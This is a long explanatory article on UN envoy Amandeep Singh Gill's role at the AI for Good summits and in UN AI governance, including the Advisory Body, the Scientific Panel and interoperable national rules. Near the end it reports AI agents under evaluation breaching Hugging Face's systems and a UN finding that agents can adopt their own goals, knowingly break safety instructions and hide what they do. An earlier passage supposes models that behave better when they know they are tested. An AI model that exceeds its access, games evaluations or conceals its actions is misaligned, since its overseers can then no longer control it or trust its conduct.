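# Amandeep Singh Gill at the AI for Good Global Summits, 2023 to 2025

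## Gill, the summit and the record of his appearances

Amandeep Singh Gill is an Indian diplomat and the senior official for technology at the United Nations. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed him Envoy on Technology (Tech Envoy) in June 2022. Since January 2025 his title has been Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Gill took part in the AI for Good Global Summit in 2023, 2024 and 2025. This yearly meeting in Geneva focuses on using artificial intelligence for development goals and has lately also covered how to govern the technology. At the summit, he is associated with three ideas: a UN source of expert advice on AI, separate national AI rules that can work together, and a real share of AI for poorer countries.

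### Career

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which organises the summit, posted a biography of Gill on its page for the 2023 meeting. He took a degree in electronics at Panjab University in Chandigarh and joined India's diplomatic service in 1992. He served in Tehran and Colombo, worked on disarmament and strategic technologies, and earned a doctorate at King's College London with a thesis on "nuclear learning" in multilateral forums. From 2016 to 2018 he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the body in Geneva where states negotiate arms control treaties.

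His work in arms control also brought him to AI. In 2017 and 2018 he chaired the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a further human decision. The talks run by consensus, so the chair has to find wording that no government will block. ITU credits Gill with helping to secure agreed recommendations in both years. He then co-led the secretariat of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Guterres convened in 2018 to advise on how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. Boston Global Forum's *Amandeep Gill*, an admiring profile, gives his title there as executive director. He also contributed to UNESCO's draft recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2020, and ran I-DAIR, a Geneva research project on digital health and AI.

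He was about to leave that job in mid-July 2022 when a Swiss reporter interviewed him for Swissinfo's *If we stick to our traditional methods, technology outpaces policy*, whose title quotes him. His new task was to follow technical developments for the UN and to get governments, companies and civil society to cooperate on them. He discussed the case for new norms on technology in Carnegie Council's 91-minute podcast *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023), five months before his first AI for Good summit as envoy. He still held the post in February 2026, when Devex published *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*.

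None of these posts gave him the power to make rules. The chair of a consensus negotiation drafts and persuades, the secretariat of an advisory panel writes recommendations, and the Tech Envoy coordinates UN bodies and talks with people outside the UN. Gill was also a member of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), according to a short biography in OECD's *2024 GPAI Summit Serbia* (2024), so he was reporting on his own group's work when he described it in 2024.

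### The AI for Good summit

ITU is the UN's agency for information and communication technology. Governments founded it in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. In her *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Ceremony Keynote address*, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2023) presented the summit as a continuation of that work of bringing governments and industry together. ITU has run AI for Good since 2017, with about 40 other UN bodies as partners and the Swiss government as co-convener. By 2024 the wider AI for Good community had 28,000 people from over 180 countries, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*.

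The summit's main purpose is to find uses of AI that serve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals for 2030 that UN members adopted in 2015. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2023 Snapshot report* (2023) says that AI could help with 134 of the detailed targets under those goals and could hinder 59. Much of the event looks like a technology fair. In 2023 there were more than 50 robots, a start-up competition, music made with AI, and talks on farm machinery and heart disease. The audience included heads of UN agencies, ministers' staff, ambassadors, company executives, academics and charities. Companies could sponsor the event, and anyone could buy a "Leader Pass" online, which gave access to a separate lounge for speakers, sponsors and UN partners.

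ITU's snapshot report puts in-person attendance in 2023 at 2,500, while ITU's *Working together for a better AI future* puts it at more than 3,000. They also differ on whether eight or nine humanoid robots appeared before the press. Both are publicity documents, and their figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

The summit has no mandate to make rules that bind countries or companies, and it passes no resolutions on behalf of states. ITU has some power of that kind in its older fields, where its member states agree binding rules on radio frequencies at treaty conferences and its standards bureau issues technical standards that governments and firms may adopt. Shortly before the 2023 summit, a media roundtable discussed whether the world needed a global regulator for AI. According to ITU's *A critical moment for global AI governance* (2023), Gabriela Ramos, then a senior official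 at UNESCO, replied that international organisations supply evidence and expertise to help countries choose better policies, "but we are not enforcers."

The summit can still bring together people who would not otherwise meet and give an idea its first hearing, which is useful to an envoy whose job is persuasion. But applause in Geneva does not commit any government to anything, and any proposal from Gill had to go through UN member states afterwards.

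### Three meetings with similar names

ITU first gave governance its own day in 2024, according to its *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*. AI Governance Day took place on 29 May, just before the two main days of the summit. The morning was a working session for about 200 senior people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and the afternoon was public. ITU's official report, *AI Governance Day* (2024), says the participants discussed which rules existed, how to put them into effect, and how to include countries that had little say. ITU renamed its governance programme the AI Governance Dialogue for the 2025 summit.

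The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is separate from the AI for Good summits. It belongs to the UN as a whole and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a year after the last summit covered here (Karim, 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). Governments sent delegations, as they do to other UN meetings. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, led India's, according to IANS's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Gill's office lists the Global Dialogue under its AI governance work, along with the new 40-expert Scientific Panel, in the site menu above *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, 2026).

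Because the names are similar, a report that Gill spoke at "the AI governance dialogue in Geneva" could refer to either an ITU conference session in 2025 or a meeting of UN member states in 2026.

### July 2023: a closed lunch

The 2023 summit ran on 6 and 7 July, at the height of the first public excitement over ChatGPT and similar systems. Bogdan-Martin, in *For the responsible and inclusive development of AI now*, described it as the first chance since the rise of generative AI for leading voices on the subject to discuss governance on a global stage. That is the host's own description, but the summit was certainly early, as the Advisory Body did not yet exist. Guterres told the summit by video that he was "planning to establish" it, The National (2023) reported, and he launched it in October.

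ITU lists Gill among the summit's speakers. Its programme for 6 July places him at an invitation-only roundtable lunch from 12:30 to 14:30. The snapshot report gives the topic as "Responsible AI: Technical solutions, governance frameworks". ITU listed 42 people for the lunch, so dividing the two hours equally would have given each less than three minutes. Most were from UN bodies. The others included Werner Vogels of Amazon, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, Christopher Sharrock of Microsoft, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his criticism of current AI, and the founder of Immersion4, one of the summit's sponsors.

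Gill probably attended the lunch. Roughly thirty of the listed names belonged to UN organisations, and ITU later counted more than 30 UN representatives in the room, so few of them can have stayed away. But no account of the lunch mentions him by name as present. ITU must also have updated the programme page since 2023, because it gives Gill the title he received only in 2025 and Ramos a job she took after leaving UNESCO.

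ITU's accounts of the summit do not quote anything Gill said at the lunch, but ITU's *Flagship United Nations AI event kicked off in Geneva at historic moment* summarizes what the group agreed. The participants wanted guardrails for generative AI and wider access to its opportunities without a wider spread of its risks. They named transparency, predictability and legal liability as problems to work on, and called for better access to AI for women, more public understanding of the technology, and policy debate in more languages and cultures. The summary does not attribute these points to individuals, so it is unclear which, if any, Gill argued for.

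Gill may also have spoken in another session that day. At 16:55 the programme had a five-minute slot on how the multi-stakeholder AI body proposed by the Secretary-General could assess risks and compare the responses of different jurisdictions. Gill was leading the UN's work on that proposal, so he is an obvious candidate. However, ITU named no speaker for the slot, although it did name speakers for the next session, two from the White House and one from the European Commission. The video timestamps for ITU's *Main Stage Day 1* (2023) list a segment called "Global AI Governance", which starts at 8 hours 35 minutes and lasts about nine minutes, but they don't include a speaker's name either. The written record is therefore not enough to attribute the talk to Gill.

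Gill's remarks elsewhere that summer and autumn are better documented. In June he told Fox News Digital that the UN saw "very clear" urgency in closing the gap in institutions for AI. Boston Global Forum's *UN Under-Secretary-General and Global Enlightenment Leader Amandeep Gill calls for AI watchdog* (2023) relays the interview under a headline stronger than its contents. The article explains that the UN could set up an advisory committee because the committee would have no governing power, and that a real watchdog would have to come from member states. In August he and Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the United Nations University, argued for the advisory group in an op-ed, which Boston Global Forum's *UN’s António Guterres convenes critical body to debate global governance* (2023) excerpts. In October, at the UN's yearly forum on internet policy, he described a body that would regularly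 review how the world governs AI and recommend ways to bring those arrangements into line with human rights, the rule of law and the common good, as transcribed in IGF's *Open Forum #78 AI Regulation and Governance at the Multilateral Level* (2023). He probably told the July lunch something similar, but these remarks come from other occasions.

### The ideas in the air in 2023

The summit produced governance proposals, but nobody adopted them. ITU's *Statement on the closing of the 2023 AI for Good Global Summit* (2023) refers only to "a variety of ideas". One was a registry of new or anticipated AI applications. Another was a global observatory on AI, which Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2023* (2023) describes as a research-based centre that would follow technical progress and trends. Participants also suggested creating new institutions or, alternatively, giving more support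 to organisations that already had the expertise.

A registry would show governments which systems exist or are in development, but its usefulness would depend on the information developers provide. An observatory could draw on published research and would need less cooperation from companies, but it would have less information about products still in development. ITU's statement does not specify who would run or fund either one, or whether companies would have to register anything. Those details determine whether a registry would be a form of regulation or a voluntary catalogue.

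ITU had a stake in whether the UN created new bodies or relied on existing ones. In its statement, ITU said the next step was to work out what was feasible and what was already available, and then to draw up a plan for the short, medium and long term. It offered the UN's inter-agency group on AI, which it leads with UNESCO, for the job. Guterres was meanwhile preparing a new expert body that would answer to him. The two plans could coexist, and later did, but each centred the UN's AI work on a different body. The consultancy Access Partnership, in its *Key takeaways from the AI for Good Global Summit 2023*, judged the ideas important and said they needed significant work before they became efficient policy.

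ITU credits the proposals to participants in general, so none can be attributed to Gill. His documented project that summer, the advisory group, was separate. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*, the group started in October with instructions to look for links between existing governance efforts and to give first recommendations by the end of the year.

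### 2024 and 2025

On 29 May 2024, Gill gave an update by video on the Advisory Body's work during the morning working session. The group was meeting in Singapore that week, and ITU's *AI Governance Day* records that Bogdan-Martin announced a live link to its co-chairs in her welcome speech to AI Governance Day. Carme Artigas, one of the co-chairs, also spoke from Singapore. This time some of Gill's words are in print, because ITU's *AI Governance Day* quotes him directly on the concentration of AI capacity. It then paraphrases his offer of UN help.

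A UN leaders' lunch took place in Geneva the next day, much like the one in 2023. ITU's *UN Leaders Roundtable Lunch* (2024) does not list Gill as a participant, which is consistent with his being in Singapore.

At the 2025 summit, held from 8 to 11 July, Gill took part in a roundtable lunch on how national AI rules could work together and in a session on AI solutions.

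## A UN source of expert advice on AI

Gill and Carme Artigas reported to AI Governance Day in May 2024 from Singapore, where the Advisory Body was holding its third and last in-person meeting. In ITU's record, Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, gave most of the update. She said the group had held more than 40 consultations with over 1,000 experts, and she listed six conclusions. She said policymakers needed reliable and timely scientific information on AI, existing governance efforts needed a regular dialogue to link them, and countries should cooperate on standards. She also called for support for the Global South, a pool of money, expertise, data and computing power for the SDGs, and a mechanism to coordinate all of this.

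Gill pointed to the coming Summit of the Future as a chance to write AI governance into a global digital compact. He also made an offer that matched Artigas's first conclusion. In ITU's paraphrase, the UN was ready to help produce assessments for policymakers in government and business, and to help scientists make better decisions. The wording left open who would write the assessments, which the group he sat on was already working out.

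### Members and method

Guterres chose the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI from government nominations and a public call for candidates. Its terms of reference, printed in the body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), required a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. There were more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to the body's draft slide presentation of the same title.

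The terms provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary", and the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists 39 names, including Gill's. His office housed the group's donor-funded secretariat, so he was probably the secretary. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, chaired the group with Artigas. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, were members. The group also included the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, two Chinese professors, the head of an AI centre at a Moscow university, a Pakistani digital rights campaigner and a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics. All of the members served in a personal capacity.

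The group first met on 27 October 2023 and published an interim report that December. The report set out five guiding principles, including that AI governance should include everyone and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The Advisory Body spent the first half of 2024 on consultation. By its own count, it held 18 "deep dives" on subjects such as education and standards, with more than 500 experts, and received over 250 written submissions. About 350 people answered a survey on AI risks. The organisers invited people from their own networks and those of Gill's office, then added experts from less represented regions. Half of the respondents still came from the UN's group of Western countries, so the survey mainly shows what well-connected experts thought and is a poor guide to world opinion.

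The final report, published on 19 September 2024, disappointed Global Partners Digital (GPD), a rights organisation that had supported the members' work. The interim report had started from the functions that global governance must perform and left the choice of institutions for later. According to GPD's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), the final version instead looked for gaps in existing governance and proposed something to fill each one, with less attention to bringing rules into line with human rights. GPD called it a "plug-in" proposal and feared that new bodies would make little difference in such a crowded field. The members admitted that they had hesitated between ambition and feasibility, and said they had judged the UN's role by what it could realistically achieve within a year.

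### Seven recommendations and no agency

The recommendations follow Artigas's six points closely:

- an independent scientific panel, with a yearly report, quarterly digests on AI for the SDGs and extra reports on new risks;
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance;
- an exchange for AI standards, with a register of definitions and of ways to measure AI systems;
- a network of centres for capacity building;
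- a global fund for AI;
- a framework for the use and exchange of AI training data;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

The office concerned Gill directly. The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted three days later, asked Guterres to propose an office that would build on Gill's own and absorb its resources. GPD worried that concentrating so much coordination in one place, probably New York, would leave outside groups with fewer ways to take part in UN technology policy.

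The terms of reference had also invited the members to advise on the functions, form and timing of a new international agency for AI, but they declined to propose one. In their consultations, nobody had yet made a convincing case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members also doubted the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, because nuclear power depends on specific materials and states control much of the supply, while AI is spread across industries and countries. AI weapons may also be inexpensive to build and easy to hide.

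This was a judgement about 2024, and the Advisory Body conceded that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear. It named developments that could justify formal talks on a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. Until then, it thought experts should keep watch, so the scientific panel would both inform ordinary policy and warn governments if advice alone was no longer enough. The report represents a "majority consensus", which no member had to endorse in full, so the text does not show who would have preferred an agency at once.

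### The argument for UN advice

Expert advice here means an account of what researchers know about AI, how sure they are and where they disagree, written for people who have to make decisions. Suppose researchers find that some models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. An advisory panel would report the finding and the strength of the evidence, and governments could ignore the report without breaking any rule. A standards body would write a test procedure that accounts for this behavior. An inspector would need the right to enter a company and run the test, and a regulator could ban a model that failed.

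The case for getting expert advice on AI from the UN has four premises. Governments need reliable knowledge of AI. A few companies and countries hold most of that knowledge. A body with members from many regions and fields would earn wider trust than any one of those companies or countries. The UN can bring such a body together.

UN advice on AI may arrive too late to be useful, though hardly anyone disputes the need for knowledge. The Scientific Panel found in 2026 that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, it increases three- to eightfold in the year between annual reports. Gill had acknowledged the problem by 2023, when he told Peltz in *The UN's tech policy chief is optimistic about AI* (2023) that UN processes "can be lengthy"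 because agreement among many parties takes time, and that the UN needed to be more agile.

The record since then is mixed. The Panel's first report came 32 months after the Advisory Body's first meeting, which is a very long time in AI. Most of that time went to political agreement and appointments, which the UN does not have to repeat for every report. Once established, the Panel took only weeks to publish a brief on an incident from the summer of 2026. Short briefs are a reasonable answer to the objection that the UN is too slow, if the experts can get the facts.

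The second premise makes that difficult. The Advisory Body observed that the cost of computing power had helped move basic AI research into private companies, and it wanted a panel to reduce the information gap between those companies and everyone else. But if companies hold the evidence, a panel without a right to see it depends on what they choose to release.

The Scientific Panel has no power to demand data from companies. Its mandate is to analyse existing research, so its members can cite a company's published results but may be unable to check them against the underlying data. The Advisory Body had hoped that the UN could offer researchers a trusted "safe harbour" in which to exchange ideas. That would help where the obstacle is suspicion between countries, but it would do little to ease a company's fear of its competitors. If the Panel did see secrets in confidence, governments would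 have to trust its account of them. The Panel can still narrow the gap between governments, because a ministry with no AI specialists can read the same summary of the public evidence as one with an institute of them.

Executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sat on the Advisory Body, which advised on how to govern their industry, and one of them was its co-chair. Under its terms of reference, the body had to respect "industry prerogatives". It then decided against an agency with powers of enforcement. There is no evidence that the executives brought about that decision, and the reasons in the report concern governments' wishes at least as much as companies'. The report also says that the concentration of decision-making in the technology sector "cannot be justified", a criticism that a corporate lobby would be unlikely to make. Still, a reader who distrusts these companies has grounds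 to ask for more than a promise that the members spoke for themselves.

Gill replied, in the interview with Peltz, that the mix was deliberate. He said the UN had to involve companies, civil society and technical experts "meaningfully", so Guterres was putting together a body that included all of them. This is a better reason to hear from companies than to give them seats, since the group could have questioned Google's engineers as witnesses and left the drafting to people without a stake.

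The UN can evidently convene experts, but so can others. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) had assembled more than 100 experts for *International AI Safety Report 2026* a month before the UN's Scientific Panel first met. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned that series of reports, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the series, now also co-chairs the UN's panel. On the science of risk alone, the UN's panel seems close to duplicating the series.

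Gill's case for the UN rested on what he called inclusiveness, legitimacy and authority. He argued that more countries would take part, that the UN had experience helping states manage nuclear, biological and chemical technology, and that commitments on AI could be linked to obligations governments had already accepted under UN human rights treaties. The first point is the strongest, because the Advisory Body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. The treaty argument doesn't apply to scientific reports, which don't commit states to anything.

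### The Scientific Panel

The Compact committed governments to a scientific panel on AI, but they took another eleven months to agree on its form. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 with the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Gill was one of several people who had pressed for a body of this kind. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit the Advisory Body's report with helping to create the Panel, and say their organisation had sent the Advisory Body a plan for an international AI panel.

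The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they must write a report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Global Dialogue. They may also write shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The resolution excludes military AI and requires reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It left out the quarterly digests that the Advisory Body had wanted. The UN describes the Panel as a standing body, although the General Assembly may reconsider its terms in a review of the Compact due in 2027.

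More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. ITU, UNESCO and Gill's office reviewed the candidates, and Guterres sent the Assembly a list of 40, with 19 women and 21 men. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Gill coordinates the secretariat, which handles logistics and gives the Panel other support on request. Under the UN's rules, he does not direct the scientific work, and no UN official reviews or approves the findings.

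The Assembly had adopted the 2025 resolution by consensus, but the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members. On 12 February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. In the debate, summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine objected to a Russian nominee who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank. Britain supported the Panel but asked it to publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreement. The United States also complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer.

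A majority of that size shows strong support for a new UN body. The opposition still matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and the US government is well placed to encourage or discourage their cooperation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes an underlying tension between governments, which want assessments that take account of politics, and scientists, who need freedom from it. He writes that institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority.

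By late 2026 the Panel had published a preliminary report and one thematic brief. The report appeared on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue, and covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children. According to a press release (United Nations, 2026), the central problem it addresses is that governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Gill said in the same release that the report had documented the uneven spread of AI's benefits, "independently verified". That overstates the Panel's role, which is to synthesise other people's research. The first full report is due in 2027.

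Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, soon objected that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. He found one passage that traces harm to decisions about design and deployment, but thought the definition undermined it. Such wording is a likely result of seeking consensus among 40 experts, but it matters because other policymakers may copy the definition. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed AI companies the Panel had assessed. The 2025 resolution obliges members to disclose their interests to the UN but does not require the UN to publish them, so outsiders cannot easily judge such links.

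The Panel released the brief on 21 September, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents today, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

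Two years earlier, the Advisory Body had said that the prospect of uncontrollable AI might be a reason to start talks on an international agency. The Panel's finding comes close to that description. But the Panel has no mandate to prescribe policy, and only member states can start such talks.

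## National AI rules that work together

ITU hosted a two-hour lunch for 200 invited guests on 10 July 2025, during the AI Governance Dialogue at its summit. It listed three speakers: Gill; Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at the University of Oxford; and Rahayu Mahzam, a minister of state in Singapore's digital ministry. The guest list included the president of Estonia, dozens of ministers, American, Chinese and Russian officials, telecoms regulators from every continent, and staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Huawei. It also included AI safety researchers, among them Dawn Song of Berkeley and people from the Canadian and Japanese safety institutes.

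What Gill told the lunch guests does not seem to be on record. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) points readers to video of the morning and afternoon sessions. For the lunch, it provides the guest list and an informal poll of about 100 guests on how they felt about the future of AI. The source for his views on making national rules work together is speeches he gave elsewhere.

He made his fullest case for interoperability a year later, on 7 July 2026, at the UN's Global Dialogue. He described four harms of its opposite, fragmentation. Developers can move to countries with weak oversight. When a system with parts from several countries hurts someone, it may be unclear whose law applies. Small firms and researchers in poorer countries cannot afford to follow many sets of rules. Governments with little expertise must either copy a dominant country's rules, which may not suit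 them, or risk losing trade and investment. He wanted "practical bridges across diverse approaches" rather than a single model for everyone, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session. His example was the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision before general release. Gill suggested connecting different countries' sandboxes so that the countries could run joint trials and share the evidence.

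### What interoperable governance means

Under interoperable governance, countries keep separate AI rules but make them compatible enough that one regulator can use evidence produced for another. They have to agree on terms, test methods and documents, but not on how much risk to accept. A facilitator from the UN's intellectual property agency, who opened the session, compared this to a travel adapter, which lets a visitor's laptop work even though countries keep their own sockets and voltages.

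In an invented example, a company makes software that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays and wants to sell it in three countries. At first, each country has its own test. Country A uses X-rays of patients whose infection a laboratory has confirmed. Country B compares the software's results with the opinion of two radiologists. Country C counts only severe cases. The software finds 92%, 96% and 98% of cases, respectively, but nobody can compare the figures because each country defines a case differently. The company pays for three trials and writes three sets of documents. If the regulator in B notices that the software often misses the disease in children, the regulator in A may never find out.

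Now suppose the three countries adopt one test method and one document format. The test uses X-rays from 1,000 people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, 100 of them children, and reports results by age. The documents describe the training data, known faults and later updates. One laboratory runs the test, and the software finds 920 of the 1,000 cases: 850 of the 900 adults (94%) and 70 of the 100 children (70%). Each regulator then applies its own law to the same result.

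| Country | Its own requirement | Its decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finds at least 90% of all cases | Approves the software |
| B | Finds at least 90% in every age group | Approves it for adults only |
| C | Finds at least 95% of all cases | Refuses it |

The company has avoided running two trials, and all three regulators know about the problem with children. Each country still decides whether a doctor must confirm the result, who pays when the software misses a case, and where hospitals may store the images. C could also demand an extra trial if its patients differ from those in the sample.

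Interoperability requires the three countries to share only the evidence, which is less than identical laws, mutual recognition of approvals or a single global regulator would require. Identical laws would set the same threshold in all three. Under mutual recognition, B and C would accept A's decision without making their own, so C would have to admit software that fails C's own requirement. A global regulator would decide for all three.

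People often use "interoperability" more loosely. ITU says in its 2025 report that interoperability does not mean identical rules, but counts "mutual recognition and harmonization" as part of it. At the July 2026 session, the Costa Rican co-chair proposed a sequence she called "minimal viable interoperability". Countries would start with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates would come later. That order makes sense because a government has little reason to trust a foreign certificate until it understands the test behind it.

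Even terms that different rules share can be hard to reconcile. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT company that has to follow rules all over the world, told the session that "transparency" in an international standard means that a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act a company needs logs and other evidence. Infosys had tried to build an AI model to match up the different rules, and found that it had to compare individual requirements two or three levels down. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese adviser, said his government and colleagues in Southeast Asia were comparing the region's framework for advanced AI with the Hiroshima Process, a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, and had found far more similarities than gaps. But the Hiroshima code is voluntary, and binding laws will probably be harder to match.

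### The argument for linking rules

The argument is that governments should link their national AI rules, because AI systems cross borders, the rules are diverging, and governments are unlikely to create one world regulator.

Few people dispute that AI crosses borders, and national rules for it clearly diverge. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months but kept them as law, while the United States set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before its release, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Advisory Body found little demand for a world regulator in 2024, and American opposition to one has been vocal since.

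The conclusion follows only if linking rules is better than doing nothing. If governments did nothing, companies would build their products for the largest or strictest market, and that market's rules would spread without negotiation. Gill's fourth harm is a reason to avoid this, since countries with little expertise would end up with rules that others wrote for other conditions. That is a good reason for Senegal or Nepal to want linked rules, but a weaker one for the EU or China. Companies have a more direct interest. Tech Policy Press' *The need for and pathways to AI regulatory and technical interoperability* reports that APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, found in 2023 that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11 to 44% a year. The range is so wide that it is mainly evidence of the direction of the effect, not its size.

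Two of Gill's four harms would remain under linked rules. In the X-ray example, a company that C has turned away can still sell in A, and a careless developer can still look for the country with the lowest threshold. Shared tests would make weak oversight easier to spot, but only a common minimum would stop it. Shared tests also don't settle which country's court hears a patient's claim. On the first day of the Global Dialogue, Guterres went further than Gill by calling for "common baselines for frontier systems", meaning the most capable ones, and for common methods to check their risks, as the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* records. Such baselines would make part of the law identical across countries, at least for a few very powerful systems.

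### Shared tests, different aims

An accuracy test for face recognition is equally valid whether a government uses the technology to find missing children or to follow dissidents. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared delegations' statements to the Global Dialogue. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI that follows international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye's and Japan's statements did not mention human rights either.

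Interoperability allows such differences by design, which is much of its appeal to diplomats. But buyers and the public may take "tested to a shared standard" to mean "acceptable". Clear labels on what a test covers would help. The choice of what to test is harder to fix. The Costa Rican co-chair pointed out that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. In her view, the countries with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks and languages get tested.

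### The United States and China

The US government has repeatedly refused to take part in anything it regards as global governance. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September he told the UN Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The government still works with other countries on some narrower issues. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that talks with allies about certain national security threats were continuing, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). By late September the United States had reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, according to the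 Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Kratsios objects to centralised control, but Gill's bridges between national rules don't involve any. American companies might also run a shared test even if their government objects, because any country can require it as a condition of sale. But a foreign regulator can usually test only the product on sale. It is mainly the US government that can examine the companies' internal records and the most capable models before release, so shared tests for dangerous systems would be much weaker without its participation.

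China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Global Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it. The next day, Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres, who was there, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but the organisation had yet to settle its leadership, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

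Speakers at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was more about optics than commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members is doubtful, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African countries among the founders, about a third. The criticism about commitments looks fair so far.

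Many multilateral initiatives on AI existed before WAICO, and ITU's 2025 report lists some 40. The G7, the OECD and a series of national summits work on governance, and the United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories concerned with supply chains for chips and AI. Gill acknowledged in a February 2026 interview with Devex that so many parallel conversations mean fragmentation. Countries do not always have to choose between the groups. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. But if each forum wrote its own definitions and tests, they would recreate the problem that interoperability is supposed to solve.

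### From the Global Digital Compact to the Global Dialogue

Governments included AI in the Global Digital Compact, an opportunity Gill had pointed to at AI Governance Day. The Compact is a political agreement, not a treaty, and its AI section creates no rules for companies. It commits governments to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It also supports compatible national approaches and calls for standards bodies to cooperate and for developing countries to receive help. Gill later called the Compact a "landmark agreement", according to The Tribune's *UN tech envoy Amandeep Singh Gill*.

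The resolution that created the Panel also set seven subjects for the Dialogue, including the "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches, and scheduled its first session alongside ITU's 2026 summit. The Dialogue cannot adopt anything binding. Its co-chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate, which gives the summary less political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

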